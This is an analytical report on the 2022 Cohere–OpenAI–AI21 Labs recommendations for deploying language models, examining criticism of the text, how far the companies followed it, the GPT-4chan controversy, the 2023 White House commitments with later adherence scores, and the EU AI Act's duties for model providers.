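Anthropic called the principles an "important step" in minimising harm. Microsoft welcomed "this and other efforts", and Google praised a step "taken by these AI providers", which implied that Google wasn't one of them. Bansemer called the principles an important contribution to a global conversation. Liang commended the companies for a first step but wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society to help write detailed norms. He added that "the legitimacy of the process" mattered as well as the result.

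Bansemer and Liang didn't sell access to a model, so they had little to adopt. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft could have said which recommendations they already followed, or when they would start following the others. VentureBeat took the support from rival developers as a possible sign of consensus. The developers probably agreed only that the recommendations were sensible, which is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to carry them out. It's also unclear how much of Google had agreed, because Radical Ventures, an investor in Cohere, listed the supporter as Google Cloud Platform.

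Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs wrote that they were "recommending" principles to providers, but didn't explicitly commit to following them themselves. Their only definite promise about their own conduct was to update the text with the wider community.

### Criticism in 2022

The day after publication, VentureBeat called the recommendations "rather abstract" and noted that there was no real way to enforce them, even against companies that signed up. It suggested that the companies might be complying informally and early with the European Union's AI Act, which it expected to have effects around 2025. This is plausible, but VentureBeat offered no evidence of the companies' motives.

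Liang had discussed the statement with representatives of all three companies in a live audio event on Twitter, which left time for only one audience question. On the CS224U Podcast he called it well-intentioned but short on detail, "an opening move". He thought what followed would matter more, and that little had happened so far. That was a harsh judgement after eleven days, though it proved accurate about the text itself.

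Potts was more concerned about liability. Suppose a provider's model passes every agreed test and then sends something hateful on behalf of a customer who didn't intend it. The provider can blame the customer for misusing the model, and the customer can blame the provider for selling a faulty product. Potts thought contracts could settle this, but guidelines couldn't because they were unenforceable. Liang wanted something like a nutrition label for models, so that customers would know what they were buying, but admitted that no label could cover every use. *Percy Liang on CRFM's first and next 30 years* (Potts, 2022) still treats the statement as a step in the right direction.

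All three companies sold access to their models through APIs. Potts called the companies important but "still small-scale" and wanted people with other expertise involved, although he saw some advantage in companies setting rules while they were small. The signatories didn't include EleutherAI, Meta or BigScience, which favoured releasing weights, or any group representing customers or labellers. Whether the companies invited any of them is unknown. Their absence may help explain why the statement has so little advice for a developer in EleutherAI's position on matters such as what to put in a licence or how to test a model before giving up control of it.

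Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argued a month later that openness let more people work on bias, including those it affected most, who were often missing from technology startups. His point applies to the statement, though he wasn't discussing it. Liang told a reporter that same month that competition was one reason most companies didn't collaborate on norms. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs were direct competitors, but they did agree on a one-page statement.

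### What the text left out

The statement sets no safety threshold that a model must meet before release. Liang and colleagues had recommended one in general terms in May, and Liang told Potts that other industries routinely had such standards. But there was no agreed test for language models. Liang's centre was still developing its own benchmark, and he expected any benchmark to cover only a tiny part of what a model could do. A numerical threshold would have been fairly arbitrary in 2022, but each company could have promised to publish its own release criteria before a launch.

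The joint statement also doesn't recommend tests for dangerous capabilities. Its recommendation on evaluation comes under unintentional harm and concerns a model's limitations, so a provider could follow it without testing how well the model could help someone who meant to do harm. The Middlebury Institute and CSET had already tested GPT-3 on extremist text and disinformation, and the three companies could have recommended similar tests. Tests for help with weapons would have been more speculative, though *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), which cites OpenAI's page, proposed work towards standards for catastrophic risks in the same month.

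Other gaps would have been easier to fill:

| Missing | What the companies could have promised | Why this was feasible in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | To publish regular figures on serious misuse | OpenAI had said in March that it was exploring ways to share such statistics |
| Outside checks | To admit an independent auditor once one existed | Liang's centre had no staff for audits, but the companies could have agreed in principle |
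| Notice of changes | To tell customers when they updated or withdrew a model | Liang and colleagues had recommended this in May |
| Deadlines | To follow each recommendation by a certain date | Countries made dated pledges on carbon emissions, as Liang pointed out |
| Consequences | To remove a company's name if it stopped following the recommendations | This needed only the agreement of the three companies |

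Liang thought an auditor would need to know how customers used a model, perhaps from their logs. This would make auditing difficult because it would conflict with customers' privacy, whereas setting a deadline would not.

### The promised update

The three companies promised an update that could have filled some of these gaps, but they don't appear to have published one. AI21 Labs still had the original introduction on its website in 2025, and OpenAI was still calling the recommendations "preliminary" in August 2026. Later papers, including *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), also cite the 2022 text. The 2024 paper dates the text to July 2022, but its reference is to the original document, so the date is probably a mistake and not evidence of a revision.

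In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body to support best practices, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Cohere and AI21 Labs were not among the founders.

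## Whether the signatories followed their own recommendations

Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs never explicitly promised to follow their joint statement, so it would be unfair to accuse them of breaking a promise. But people can reasonably ask whether the three companies followed the advice they gave to competitors.

The table covers the recommendations that outsiders can check, using documents published up to late 2026. It leaves out the recommendations on diverse teams and broad input, for which the companies gave no measure. The main sources for usage rules are OpenAI's 2026 policy, Cohere's *Usage Policy* (last updated in November 2024) and AI21 Labs' usage guidelines. The entries on model testing draw partly on Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* and on Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), which records what AI21 Labs disclosed about its Jurassic-2 model. "Unclear" means that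 a company's usage rules don't settle the question, though the company may still have acted on the recommendation.

| Recommendation | OpenAI | Cohere | AI21 Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid spam and fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forbid classifying people by protected characteristics | Yes | Yes at first; the 2024 policy expressly forbids it only with biometric data | Yes |
| Name fields that need extra scrutiny | Twelve, including housing and medicine | Several, including employment and healthcare | None in its usage guidelines |
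| Enforce the rules | Monitoring, filters and bans; no general review of applications since November 2022 | Rate limits, suspension, and review of uses that developers declare sensitive | Suspension; no approval needed before launch |
| Evaluate models | Tests for dangerous capabilities, with some results published | Bias results for Command R | No public evidence of rigorous harm tests before Jurassic-2's release |
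| Document weaknesses | Says it publishes what its systems "can and can't do" | Names less rigorously tested languages and uses it advises against | Lists faults such as inaccuracy and Western bias, with examples |
| Publish lessons on safety and misuse | Threat reports since February 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Set standards for labellers' conditions | Unclear; Sama's work ended before the statement | Unclear | Says it checked, but shares details only with customers, in confidence |

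### Gaps in the usage rules

The joint statement gives one example of an unsuitable high-risk use, classifying people by protected characteristics, and AI21 Labs bans it in almost the same words. Cohere's early guidelines also banned it, even when a developer inferred the characteristics from text. Cohere's 2024 policy names only inference from biometric data, such as images of faces. A shop that used Cohere's model to guess customers' religion from their emails might break the policy's clauses on privacy or illegal profiling, but no clause plainly forbids the guessing.

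AI21's guidelines forbid automated decisions that harm people because of protected characteristics, whatever the field. But they don't name any field that needs extra scrutiny, so a developer building a medical chatbot wouldn't learn from them that it needs more care than a copywriting tool.

Both gaps could be oversights. Anyone can find them by comparing two short documents, but compliance with most of the other recommendations is harder to check.

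### What AI21 Labs told Stanford

AI21 Labs told Stanford CRFM that it set safety targets for each version of a model, kept training until the model met them, and had executives approve the release. It also said it hired a vendor to run up to 15,000 test prompts over four rounds to look for bias, toxicity and misinformation. However, Stanford found no clear evaluation of harm with results published by the time Jurassic-2 came out.

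The company mostly offered pairs of answers from before and after it worked on a fault. When asked for some of history's greatest leaders, the model first named Churchill and three American presidents. After the company's changes, it named Churchill, Lincoln, Nelson Mandela, Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr. The second answer is better, but one prompt can't show how much bias remained. Stanford gave the company no credit for measuring the improvement.

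Stanford scored companies on what they disclosed, not on what they did. AI21 Labs earned a point for reporting that it did not filter harmful content out of its training data. That choice doesn't necessarily conflict with the joint statement's advice to minimise bias, because filtering can itself introduce bias. AI21 Labs earned another point for reporting that it did no data augmentation, although it had written elsewhere in the same record that outside organisations helped with augmentation. A company can therefore look transparent while giving inconsistent answers, unless somebody follows up on them.

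On labour, AI21 Labs said it had done due diligence but could not publish the details under its contracts. It did not disclose wages, the labellers' countries or their employer, so the public can't tell whether it held its contractors to high standards. OpenAI's record is also unclear, because the disputed conditions at Sama date from before June 2022 and so aren't evidence of whether OpenAI followed the recommendation afterwards.

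### Application approval after 160 days

On 9 November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications, 160 days after it had listed application approval among the measures that enforcement "may include".

On a charitable reading, OpenAI acted consistently with the joint statement, which left the method of enforcement open. If monitoring worked better than review, as OpenAI expected, keeping review only because it was among the statement's examples would have wasted time.

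A provider would presumably violate the recommendation only if it had no enforcement at all, and few companies that sell access to a model have none. Computing is expensive, so providers have their own reasons to limit requests, and a limit meant to keep the servers running also counts as a safety measure under the joint statement.

Rate limits like Cohere's may do little to prevent misuse. An earlier version of Cohere's instructions for going live allowed 5 text-generating calls a minute with a free trial key and 10,000 with a production key. A developer who declared no sensitive use could get a production key in less than three minutes, and a spammer with one could make 14.4 million calls a day. Cohere also had stronger safeguards, but the joint statement didn't require them.

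The charitable reading is right about the wording, but the critic is mostly right that the text constrained nothing. Its firmer parts do at least give grounds for complaint about Cohere's narrower ban and AI21's missing list of fields. On enforcement, however, where hosting gives a provider its main advantage, the three companies recommended almost nothing that they weren't already doing.

### Open-weight releases by all three companies

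All three companies have since published model weights, testing their hope that the principles would be useful "regardless of release strategy". Cohere released the weights of Command R and Command R+ in 2024 for non-commercial use. Contrary Research wrote in a profile of AI21 Labs that the company's models were known for open weights, among other things. In autumn 2025, a few months after OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models, AI21 Labs (2025) announced a model that people could run on their own phone or computer.

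Most of the principles still apply to such models. Cohere's model card for Command R, for example, compares the model's treatment of groups by gender, race and religion, warns that 13 of its 23 languages were tested less rigorously, and advises against using the model alone for decisions about jobs, housing or financial services.

A developer that publishes a model's weights has fewer ways to enforce its usage rules. It gives up rate limits and monitoring, and it can't make anyone use a content filter. It can approve the first download, but not the copies that people pass on, so it relies mainly on the licence. Cohere Labs, Cohere's research arm, forbids people to use its models or their derivatives for purposes such as violence and harassment, or to let others do so. Someone who ran Command R at home to write threats would break these terms, but Cohere would learn of it only if the threats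 came to light and somebody traced them to the model. Because Cohere would see less of the misuse that occurs, it would also have fewer lessons to publish.

The companies said they hoped the principles would be useful, without claiming that every measure works everywhere. Still, they told providers to "build systems and infrastructure" for enforcement and made no exception for published weights. Taken strictly, this instruction is impossible for a developer of open-weight models to follow. If a licence counts as enforcement, the instruction adds very little to the advice to publish rules. The companies could have resolved this in an update by saying what a developer should do before releasing its weights to make up for the controls it will lose.

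Cohere now restricts paying customers more than before on some newer hosted models. According to its *Different Types of API Keys and Rate Limits*, production keys for models such as Command A Reasoning allow only 1,000 calls a month, the same as trial keys, and customers who want more must contact the sales department. Cohere will therefore hear about a large product before it launches, but the rule is probably commercial, since these requests go to sales.

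### Why nobody could compel them

A company faces consequences for ignoring a recommendation only if someone notices, establishes the facts, decides that they amount to a breach and imposes a penalty. The public can't establish the facts about AI21's labour standards because the contracts are confidential. OpenAI publicly announced the end of registration, so the change was easy to notice, but only OpenAI had the data to judge whether monitoring was working better than review. It didn't have to publish that data or answer questions from Cohere and AI21 Labs, and if they had objected, no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

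The companies also faced pressure from customers, though it didn't always favour safety. AI21 Labs was willing to show large customers, under a non-disclosure agreement, details of its labour protections that the public couldn't see, so a bank could have refused to buy until it was satisfied with them. But many of OpenAI's customers were small developers who wanted to launch quickly, and they welcomed it when OpenAI loosened its review.

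Employees know more than customers do. They can object internally, resign or speak publicly, as Steven Adler did when he later wrote about the sexual content OpenAI had found in 2021. But they may lose income and friends if they do, and confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say. Reputation matters to a company that recruits researchers and sells to cautious businesses, but outsiders can judge the company only on what they can see.

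Consumer-protection law comes closest to compelling companies to follow the recommendations. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about something important to them. The joint statement would be a poor basis for such a case, because recommending a practice isn't the same as claiming to follow it. Companies face more legal risk when they describe their own conduct. Cohere, for example, promises to review sensitive uses within 72 business hours, and OpenAI says that it monitors for violations with "clear review processes". If a company knew that a claim like this was false, a regulator might have a case. The case would be much weaker if the company had said nothing, or had openly announced that it was dropping a safeguard, so a cautious company has a reason to keep its promises vague.

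### GPT-4chan and the limits of peer censure

In June 2022, researchers tried a different kind of pressure against Yannic Kilcher, who had no connection with the joint statement. On 3 June, the day after the statement was published, Kilcher released a video about bots he had deployed on 4chan using a model he called GPT-4chan. According to The Gradient (2022), he also published the model's weights, the code for running it on a server and a website where anyone could try it, but not the code for the bots.

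Gorwa and Veale (2023) explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that Hugging Face, which hosted the weights, had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first let the model stay, provided that Kilcher warned people about its faults and that visitors could no longer try it on the page, according to the AI Incident Database. Criticism continued, and The Algorithmic Bridge reports that a researcher at Cohere called for the weights to be removed completely. Hugging Face then blocked all downloads. In the discussion *Conditions for availability*, its staff said they had found no licence or access check that would ensure people used the model only for research. They also regretted not asking Kilcher to wait when he contacted them a few weeks before the release.

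By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Participants in the Hugging Face discussion shared links to two of those copies.

On 21 June, Percy Liang and the political scientist Rob Reich circulated the statement *Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan* (2022). They accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech to detect it, but objected that Kilcher had posted more than 30,000 hateful comments without disclosing that a bot wrote them. By 5 July, 360 people had signed, including Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, and three OpenAI employees, one of them its head of policy research. Nobody signed as an employee of AI21 Labs.

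The statement can't have caused the removal, because Hugging Face had already blocked the model. The earlier criticism worked better because it reached a company that controlled the main download page and cared what its users thought, though the company couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

Kilcher himself was harder to influence. In the discussion *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, he asked one of his critics, the AI safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner, for one concrete harm that GPT-J or a list of swear words couldn't also have caused. The Gradient replied that a model already trained to produce hate speech saves a malicious person some work, which seems right. But public disapproval does little to deter someone who benefits from attention. The Gradient's article reports that the video had become Kilcher's fifth most popular, and that messages on his Discord server suggest he had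 partly expected the hostile reaction. Oakden-Rayner's public criticism also drew transphobic abuse against her, which Kilcher condemned.

Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* objected that a mass letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Kilcher's conduct deserved criticism, but the choice of target matters. Gomez and the OpenAI employees risked very little by signing, because Kilcher was not their colleague or their employer. A letter against their own companies would have taken much more courage. It would also have been harder to write, because a company that quietly drops a safeguard leaves less to quote than 30,000 hateful posts.

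Liang and Reich also wrote that the AI community lacked norms for responsible development and deployment. Gomez signed their statement 19 days after his company published its recommendations with OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Those recommendations included a ban on spam and astroturfing, which describes the bots fairly well, but the statement doesn't mention the recommendations. Apparently even people at the companies that wrote them did not yet regard them as norms for the whole field.

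The letter's 360 signatories agreed that people should not secretly use bots to imitate human posters. Someone planning a similar stunt would therefore expect disapproval from future colleagues. That may deter a student who wants a career in research, but it would not deter an anonymous troll.

### In defence of non-binding standards

One advantage of the recommendations was speed. The three competitors published them in June 2022, when hardly any legislature had considered language models in detail, and a provider could start using them that day. The companies also did not have to agree on penalties. Doing so might have delayed the text or prevented it.

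Non-binding rules are also easier to correct. Cohere's early guidelines banned any attempt to influence political opinions, which would rule out help with an ordinary newspaper column. They also banned belittling victims of serious harm, "even if unintentional", and sharing positive text to distract from harmful acts. These rules were well meant, but few companies could have applied them consistently. By 2024 Cohere had replaced the ban on political influence with a somewhat narrower one on propaganda and attempts to manipulate public opinion. If the early list had been law, changing it would have taken far longer, and developers might have faced penalties for harmless products in the meantime.

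Publishing the recommendations also gives other people something specific to improve. It allowed Liang to criticize their lack of detail, and regulators can borrow the useful parts without starting again.

These are good reasons for leaving the details open in 2022, but not for omitting a duty to explain changes. British companies listed on the stock exchange follow a stricter rule, "comply or explain", which lets them depart from the country's corporate governance code if they give their reasons. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have ended its application review when it did, but it would have had to publish how often the review had caught something and what it expected monitoring to catch instead. Cohere and AI21 Labs would then have had evidence for deciding whether to drop their own checks.

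## From the 2022 recommendations to the 2023 commitments and binding law

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government about their own conduct, whereas a year earlier Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs had only recommended practices to providers in general. The Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

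### Who signed, and for which models

| Round | Companies |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| July 2024 | Apple |

OpenAI signed in the first round and Cohere in the second, while AI21 Labs never signed. Cohere is Canadian, so AI21 Labs's location in Israel doesn't explain its absence. The Biden administration had consulted Israel's government, among others, while developing the commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Whether the administration invited AI21 Labs is unknown. OpenAI and Cohere signed further safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but AI21 Labs did not.

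The July commitments that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market, so they covered nothing OpenAI was already selling through its API. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version, instead covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. This made more sense for a company like Cohere, whose next model could be a large improvement on its last without beating GPT-4. But a signatory can still sell millions of people a cheap model slightly weaker than its best one without the model-specific commitments applying. The joint statement did not exclude models based on how powerful they were.

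### The two texts compared

| Subject | Joint statement, 2022 | White House commitments, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Forbid harmful uses in a usage policy | Test models for misuse, and report which uses are inappropriate |
| Enforcement against customers | Build systems for it, such as rate limits, filters, application approval or monitoring | Nothing comparable |
| Bias | Reduce its sources in training data | Test for it, study it and report on it |
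| Limitations | Document known weaknesses | Publish a report with each significant new model |
| Dangerous capabilities | Nothing specific | Test for help with weapons and hacking, and for the ability to self-replicate, partly with outside experts |
| Model weights | Nothing | Protect unreleased weights from thieves and insiders |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Nothing | Offer bounties, contests or prizes |
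| AI-made content | Nothing | Mark audio and visual content |
| Lessons about safety and misuse | Publish them | Share information with other companies and governments |
| Labellers | Set high standards for their working conditions | Nothing |
| Public benefit | Nothing specific | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change |

The 2023 commitments also cover misuse, bias and published limitations, but on misuse the focus moved from controlling customers to examining the model. A company could test a model thoroughly, publish the results, sell access to anyone and never close an account, and still meet its commitments to the White House. The commitments leave out application approval, as well as usage monitoring, content filters and rate limits, the controls that hosting makes possible.

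None of the 2023 documents explains this. One plausible reason is that the commitments had to suit Meta, which was publishing model weights and so couldn't have monitored everyone who used them. OpenAI had also stopped reviewing its customers' applications eight months earlier.

The new commitment to protect model weights matters a great deal for hosted models, because anyone who stole them could run the model without any of the provider's controls. The commitment doesn't prevent a company from publishing its own weights.

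The commitment to mark AI-made content covers sound and images but not text, so it would not have applied to the machine-written political posts that worried researchers when GPT-3 came out.

Sharing information privately avoids showing more people how to get around a safeguard, though the public may learn less. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* suggests that the White House's endorsement might ease fears that competition law limits safety cooperation between rivals. Four of the signatories launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the July announcement.

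The commitments mention workers only as people who should be educated and trained to benefit from AI. TIME had published its investigation of the Kenyan labellers about six months earlier, so the companies and the government almost certainly knew about the issue.

### Where the missing practices reappeared

Voluntary guidance from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, covers some of what the White House text left out. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) has 22 guidelines, and more of them apply to more capable models. They include incident reporting, outside inspection and rules for retiring a model, all of which the joint statement lacked.

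A later edition, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, has a checklist for advanced models behind an API. At a minimum, providers should limit access "through approved applications", check customers' identity or eligibility, and use rate limits and content filters. They should also pay labellers more than the local living wage, give them clear instructions and let them opt out of tasks. Of these labour measures, the three companies had mentioned only the opt-out in 2022. A living wage is also easier to check than the "high standards" they recommended then, at least for someone with access to payslips.

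The guidance also recommends that developers of some open models build in safety features that users can't easily remove, and it acknowledges that a developer can't shut down systems that others have built from its published weights. This is roughly the advice for open releases that the 2022 recommendations lacked, although fine-tuning may undo such safety features.

### Influence or resemblance

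Some of the guidance's wording is very close to the joint statement's. Both advise providers to minimise "potential sources of bias in training corpora", then turn to techniques to minimise unsafe behaviour. The phrase probably came from the joint statement or from a source common to both, but the guidance doesn't cite the joint statement. Partnership on AI lists an OpenAI employee, but nobody from Cohere or AI21 Labs, in the working group that helped write the guidance. That employee could have introduced the wording, but there is no proof of this.

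The evidence is weaker for the White House commitments. Neither version mentions the joint statement, and no participant seems to have described it as a model. OpenAI had co-written the 2022 statement, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had supplied favourable comments for it. The chief executives of all four companies met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May 2023, and the companies signed the commitments in July. This overlap shows only that people who knew the 2022 statement could have drawn on it.

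Sam Altman cited the joint statement before the commitments were made, as the 49th of 50 references in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023). He used it to support a sentence about fostering collaboration, not as a basis for regulation. His proposals to the senators were much stronger, including licences or registration for models above a certain level of capability, with tests before release and published results.

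His account of OpenAI's own practices is closer to the July commitments than the joint statement is. OpenAI had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release, launched a bug bounty, introduced controls against insider threats and kept the weights of its most powerful models within OpenAI and Microsoft. So OpenAI was already doing, or said it was doing, much of what it promised the White House. The commitments may have been more demanding for companies that signed later.

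### How researchers measured adherence

The commitments came with no inspector and no reporting deadline, so outsiders had to find their own ways to check them. One way was to ask the companies, though the answers depended on what each company chose to disclose. In July 2024, MIT Technology Review got answers from six of the seven original signatories, all but Inflection, and found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information. In December 2024, the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, asked Amazon for a statement about its commitments. At one point, an Amazon employee replied that staff absences had delayed the information and promised an answer by the following Tuesday.

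*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a more systematic method, dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applying them to all 16 signatories. It counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. On this evidence, only Google and Inflection met the indicator on trust and safety teams, which required a company to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

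Two researchers scored each indicator separately, and the whole group settled disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. Since slightly more than half of the final answers were positive, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so this agreement is only moderate. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

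The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. Cohere got 43% and Apple came last with 13%. The results by commitment were:

| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by attack (red-teaming) | 35% | 100% | 33% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 100% | 25% |
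| Security of weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 0% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| Marking AI-made content | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 71% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 50% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% |

The two figures for weight security differ because the study gives Palantir 0% in one place and 100% in another. The average is low with either score.

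OpenAI's result on public reporting is the most relevant one for the joint statement. OpenAI had the highest total score but missed two of the seven points for public reporting, one for reporting limitations and one for reporting appropriate uses. To earn the limitations point, a company had to describe faults specific to its model, not faults of AI in general. That indicator is the closest to OpenAI's own 2022 advice to document known weaknesses. Cohere earned both of the points that OpenAI missed.

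Cohere's total is less reassuring because four of its 13 points were for marking audio and visual content. It presumably received these points because it made only language models and had nothing to mark. Without those indicators, it would have 9 of 26 points, or 35%. Its score is also 35% if each of the eight commitments counts equally, whereas the ordinary total gives more weight to commitments with more indicators.

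Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The July signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because the forum's six members are all of the July signatories except Inflection, which scored 37%. Inflection's result suggests that signing early did little by itself. Large companies with big safety teams certainly publish more and probably do more too.

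### What the scores leave out

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. The companies had never promised to publish what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting. They also have good reason to be discreet about how they protect their weights, since a detailed description could help a thief. Still, for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had disclosed something, so companies don't need to withhold everything.

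The scores can also be too generous. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to a forum on safety standards because they had joined a consortium run by a US government institute. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though they thought encryption on its platforms prevented abuse from being detected. They were stricter than the companies on other indicators. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty but got no point because it hadn't stated that the bounty covered its AI systems.

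The bigger problem is that nobody scored the same companies before they signed. The commitments may have contributed very little to OpenAI's 83% score, given what Altman had already told the Senate. Separating the effect of a promise from what a company would have done anyway requires knowing what changed afterwards, which few companies have published. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies report what they did to meet it. They also recommend more precise wording, and different commitments for companies with different roles. They praise Anthropic for a page that matches each of its promises with its actions, though the page is Anthropic's own assessment.

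### What makes a promise binding

The White House commitments had some force from the start. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprinted the list on its own website, where customers could read it as a description of OpenAI's conduct. This would be a better basis than the joint statement for a case about misleading customers, but a regulator would have trouble proving that a company had failed at something as vague as "protecting children". The law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) said the commitments provided "some measure of accountability" while binding rules made their way through the legislature. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) called them valuable in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but said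 they had to lead to binding regulation.

A law turns a promise into a duty by defining who must do what and giving an authority the power to investigate and punish breaches. The European Union's AI Act does this for general-purpose models, which include large language models. Providers' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model through its API, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

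The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. GPT-3, the model for which OpenAI developed its system of reviews and filters, took about 3 × 10²³ to train, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

Wang and colleagues could see only what companies published. Illinois's audit law of July 2026 addresses this weakness by letting an auditor ask for internal records. How much this helps depends on what the auditor compares the records with. If a developer writes a modest safety policy, an audit may show only that the developer followed it.

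The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also involves auditors but is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is more specific than most of the 2023 commitments, since anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. But a company that dismissed its auditor could face criticism for breaking the accord without having broken a law.

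The 2023 commitments may or may not still apply. The companies intended them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but didn't specify in which country. Wang and colleagues note that the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI did not undo the commitments. A company could argue that EU law has replaced some of them, though that would be a weak argument to make to an American customer.

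### Which of the 2022 practices are now legal duties

Some of the 2022 recommendations now have a counterpart in EU law, but it is often narrower:

| Recommendation of 2022 | Position under the EU's AI Act in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a usage policy | Providers must include the policy that applies to a model in the information they give to developers who build on it. The Act doesn't set out what the policy must forbid |
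| Ban classifying people by protected characteristics | The Act itself bans systems that infer traits such as race or religion from biometric data, with some exceptions |
| Enforce the usage policy | No general duty. Providers of models with systemic risk must reduce that risk, which may require filters or monitoring |
| Evaluate models | Required for models with systemic risk, including tests by attack |
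| Reduce bias in training data | Providers must document how they detect bias, where this applies |
| Document weaknesses | Providers must help developers understand a model's capabilities and limitations |
| Publish lessons on misuse | No. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public |
| Build diverse teams and set standards for labellers | No specific duty, though ordinary employment law applies |

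Open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The law's ban on biometric classification is about as narrow as the one in Cohere's 2024 usage policy, and Cohere may have got the idea from the law.

Documenting a model's limitations has come closest to being a general legal duty, followed by evaluating the model, which is mandatory only for the largest ones. There is much less law on how a provider should treat its customers, which was the main subject of OpenAI's early work on the API. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists filters and limiting API access to vetted users only as examples of ways to reduce systemic risk.

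Model providers have no legal duty to approve their customers' applications, and the AI Act mostly puts that kind of check on the customer. In 2020, OpenAI would have reviewed a recruitment tool built on its model. Under the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which do not apply yet, the company that builds such a tool will have to show that the tool meets the requirements.
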